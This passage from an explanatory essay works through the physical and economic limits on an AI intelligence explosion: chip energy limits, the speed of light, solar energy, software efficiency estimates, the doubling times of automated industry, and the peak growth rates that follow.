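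Epoch AI estimates that the current kind of chip could still become 200 times more efficient, which is fewer than eight of those doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years, this would take about 15 years, and reaching Landauer's limit would take 43.

Chips will probably stop short of the limit. A circuit reaches Landauer's minimum only if it works infinitely slowly, and chips also use energy to move data. If an operation needed 1,000 erasures instead of 10, there would be almost seven fewer doublings left. Cooling the chips doesn't help on Earth. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a hundredth as much energy as at room temperature, but a refrigerator needs at least 99 times that smaller amount to pump the heat out, so the total is no lower.

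Reversible computing could avoid the limit, because Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that destroy information. For example, if an adder outputs the sum of two numbers along with one of them, subtraction recovers the other, so the adder has erased nothing. A computer built from such steps has no known minimum energy per operation, though it has to store its intermediate results or undo them.

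Reversible computing would also have to run slowly, because in typical designs the energy per operation falls only in proportion to the speed. A hundred times as many chips, each running at a tenth of the speed, would do ten times as many operations on the same power. Reversible computing would therefore raise the limit that energy puts on computation, but only for someone who can build enormous numbers of chips.

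### Limits on speed

Quantum mechanics sets another limit, which applies to reversible computers too. A system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. The physicist Seth Lloyd used this result in 2000 to calculate that one kilogram of matter can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, assuming that all of its mass has become energy available for computing.

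A current AI chip performs roughly 10^16 simple operations per second. If it weighs about a kilogram with its packaging, its speed would have to double about 115 times to reach Lloyd's bound. Lloyd's ideal computer would have a temperature of several hundred million degrees, so the bound is useless as an engineering target, but it does show that a finite amount of matter cannot compute infinitely fast.

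The speed of light becomes a limit much sooner. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Suppose a training run consists of a million successive updates to a model, and each update requires a signal to cross the whole computer and return.

| Width of the computer | Time for a signal to cross and return | Minimum time for a million updates |
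|---|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | 7 millionths of a second | 7 seconds |
| Diameter of the Earth | 0.09 seconds | 1 day |
| Diameter of Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 63 years |

For a data centre, this delay is tiny compared with the length of current training runs. But a computer spread around the Sun could not train a single model this way in any reasonable time. It would have to work as many smaller computers that rarely communicate. Expanding into space therefore adds computing power without shortening the generation time, and may lengthen it.

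### Heat, sunlight and space

More energy allows more computing even if chips stop improving. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, or about 18 doublings.

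Forethought's factor of 3,000 is generous. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so 3,000 times current use would be about half of all absorbed sunlight. That would leave little for forests, farms or a normal climate.

Other energy sources reach a limit earlier because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but nuclear power and energy beamed down from space add heat. At 60 times today's energy use, the added heat would equal 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. That much heat would have more than half the direct heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in six years.

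Moving the computers off the planet removes the heat problem. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and Forethought counts this as room for another billionfold growth, or 30 doublings. Even so, energy use that doubled every year would grow from today's level to the Sun's entire output in only 44 years.

After that, growth would depend on reaching other stars. A civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light reaches a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of the time since it set out. After a century the volume grows by 3% a year, and after a millennium by 0.3% a year, with the rate continuing to fall towards zero. Once the sphere is wider than the thickness of our galaxy's disc, the number of stars within it grows more slowly than its volume, roughly as the square of the time.

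In an online discussion of *This Can't Go On*, an essay about the limits to economic growth, a reader looked up how many stars an expanding economy could reach in 150 years and found 7,594. The reader thought the true number was higher, but by less than a factor of ten. Even if every star supplied as much energy as the Sun, 7,594 stars would allow only about 13 doublings, or one every twelve years on average.

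### How much better could software become?

Software has no limit as clear as Landauer's. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best, but nobody knows how good that one is. Forethought uses human learning as a benchmark. It estimates that a person's learning takes about 10^24 operations over a lifetime, and assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 to train. Training would then have to become 100,000 times more efficient just to be as efficient as human learning.

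In Forethought's paper on the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden estimated that training could improve by another four to ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the brain. There is room to improve on the brain because people spend only a small part of their lives studying, often from poor material. Evolution also found the brain's learning methods by blind search, and was limited to brains that a body can grow and feed. Adding the first five orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12, or about 40 doublings.

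The first five orders of magnitude assume that an AI would need 10^29 operations to match top experts, a figure Forethought extrapolated from earlier GPT models. If an AI needed only 10^27, it would have a hundred times less room for improvement after that point. The remaining orders come from interviews in which people guessed how large various gains might be. Replying to a reader, one of the Forethought paper's authors called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that a much wider range would be reasonable. The author noted that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable. It could also make small ones more probable.

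Forethought's paper on three types of intelligence explosion adds up the room from each source:

- Software alone: 12 orders of magnitude.
- Software and chip technology: 18.
- Software, chip technology and more chips, using energy captured on Earth: 23.
- The same with all of the Sun's energy: 32.

These numbers measure effective compute, and capability may grow much less. In recent years, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about 1,000 times as much effective compute. If that relationship continued, 23 orders of magnitude would allow roughly eight more such jumps. Whether that is a lot depends on what the jumps would enable an AI system to do, which we can't work out from physics.

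### How fast could factories multiply?

Using all this energy requires building chips, power plants and factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could build them. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017. If robots did all the work and industry reinvested everything it produced, physical output could double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. Binder forecasts a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests only half its output.

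The calculation assumes no new technology. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is only about four doublings, but he expects AI to take over the remaining tasks by then.

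The estimate is better grounded than the one for software because it is based on existing production methods, but it applies only once the automated economy is running. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years, since today's industry would have to build the first robots and automated factories.

Better technology could make production much faster. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder looks for the fastest way to expand the energy supply. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to make. This time limits how fast an economy that runs on solar panels can grow. Large solar plants now take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers design the panels to last decades.

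Binder instead designs a system of light panels, power lines and storage that lasts only one year. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, it generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Factories also take energy and time to build, which brings the doubling time to 16 days. With transport delays, the doubling time for different versions ranges from about ten days to a month.

Nobody has built such a system, and some of its parts, such as the solar cells, are not yet in large-scale use. Binder thinks robots and computer chips might hold growth back more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains. His result is best read as a limit on how fast energy could grow, and the whole economy might grow much more slowly.

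Organisms show that matter can copy itself even faster. The fastest algae double every couple of hours. Forethought uses fruit flies as an example because they have brains and therefore reproduce computing power. One pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling roughly every day. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and algae don't supply electricity. Forethought acknowledges that machines that make general-purpose chips might take longer to double, but it would be surprised if evolution had found the fastest possible way to reproduce.

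Growth this fast would soon run out of room. Binder calculates that solar panels on all of the world's land would supply about 6 × 10^15 watts. Starting from 1.8 × 10^13 watts, close to the world's current energy use, a system that doubled every 16 days would cover all the land in four and a half months. Before that, at about 10^14 watts, this design would exhaust the known reserves of caesium and iodine, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

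### How high could the growth rate go?

With a power law, N doublings multiply the growth rate by 2^(N(p−1)), as derived earlier. The table applies this formula to different amounts of room for growth, assuming that p stays constant and nothing else slows growth before it reaches the physical limit.

| Room for growth | Doublings | Peak growth rate if p = 1.1 | Peak growth rate if p = 1.5 | Peak growth rate if p = 2 |
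|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 orders of magnitude | 13 | 2.5 times the initial rate | 90 times | 8,000 times |
| 12 orders (software) | 40 | 16 times | 1 million times | 10^12 times |
| 18 orders (software and chip technology) | 60 | 63 times | 1 billion times | 10^18 times |
| 23 orders (with Earth's energy) | 76 | 200 times | 3 × 10^11 times | 10^23 times |

Every entry is finite, so these limits rule out growth rates that rise without bound. But they hardly narrow down the peak growth rate. Even with only 13 doublings left, the peak could be 2.5 or 8,000 times the initial rate, depending on an exponent that researchers have not been able to measure well.

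The largest entries are also impossible because effective compute would have to double in far less time than it takes to train a model. If it doubled every 100 days at first, a millionfold higher growth rate would mean a doubling every nine seconds. Forethought considers a doubling every day or so conceivable, about 100 times the recent pace. It bases this on the fruit fly example and on improvements to existing models that developers could build and test within a day.

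Combining this speed limit with room for 40 doublings gives much less extreme results. Suppose again that the first doubling would take 100 days at the initial growth rate, and that no doubling can take less than a day.

| Exponent p | Peak growth rate | What stops the acceleration | Time until the room runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the initial rate | growth never accelerates | 11 years |
| 1.1 | 16 times the initial rate | the room runs out | 3.7 years |
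| 1.5 | 100 times | the shortest doubling time | 10 months |
| 2 | 100 times | the shortest doubling time | 6 months |

All four paths end at the same level, a trillion times the starting one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise argues that hyperbolic growth in general probably breaks down earlier than exponential growth, but not necessarily at a lower level.

Like the returns ratio r, the exponent p should fall as AI systems approach a limit. Suppose p starts at 1.5 and falls steadily to 0.5 over the 40 doublings. The growth rate then rises only until p reaches 1, after 20 doublings. At that point it is 32 times its initial value, whereas it would reach a million times that value if p stayed at 1.5 for all 40 doublings. The peak therefore depends as much on how early returns begin to fall as on where the final limit is.
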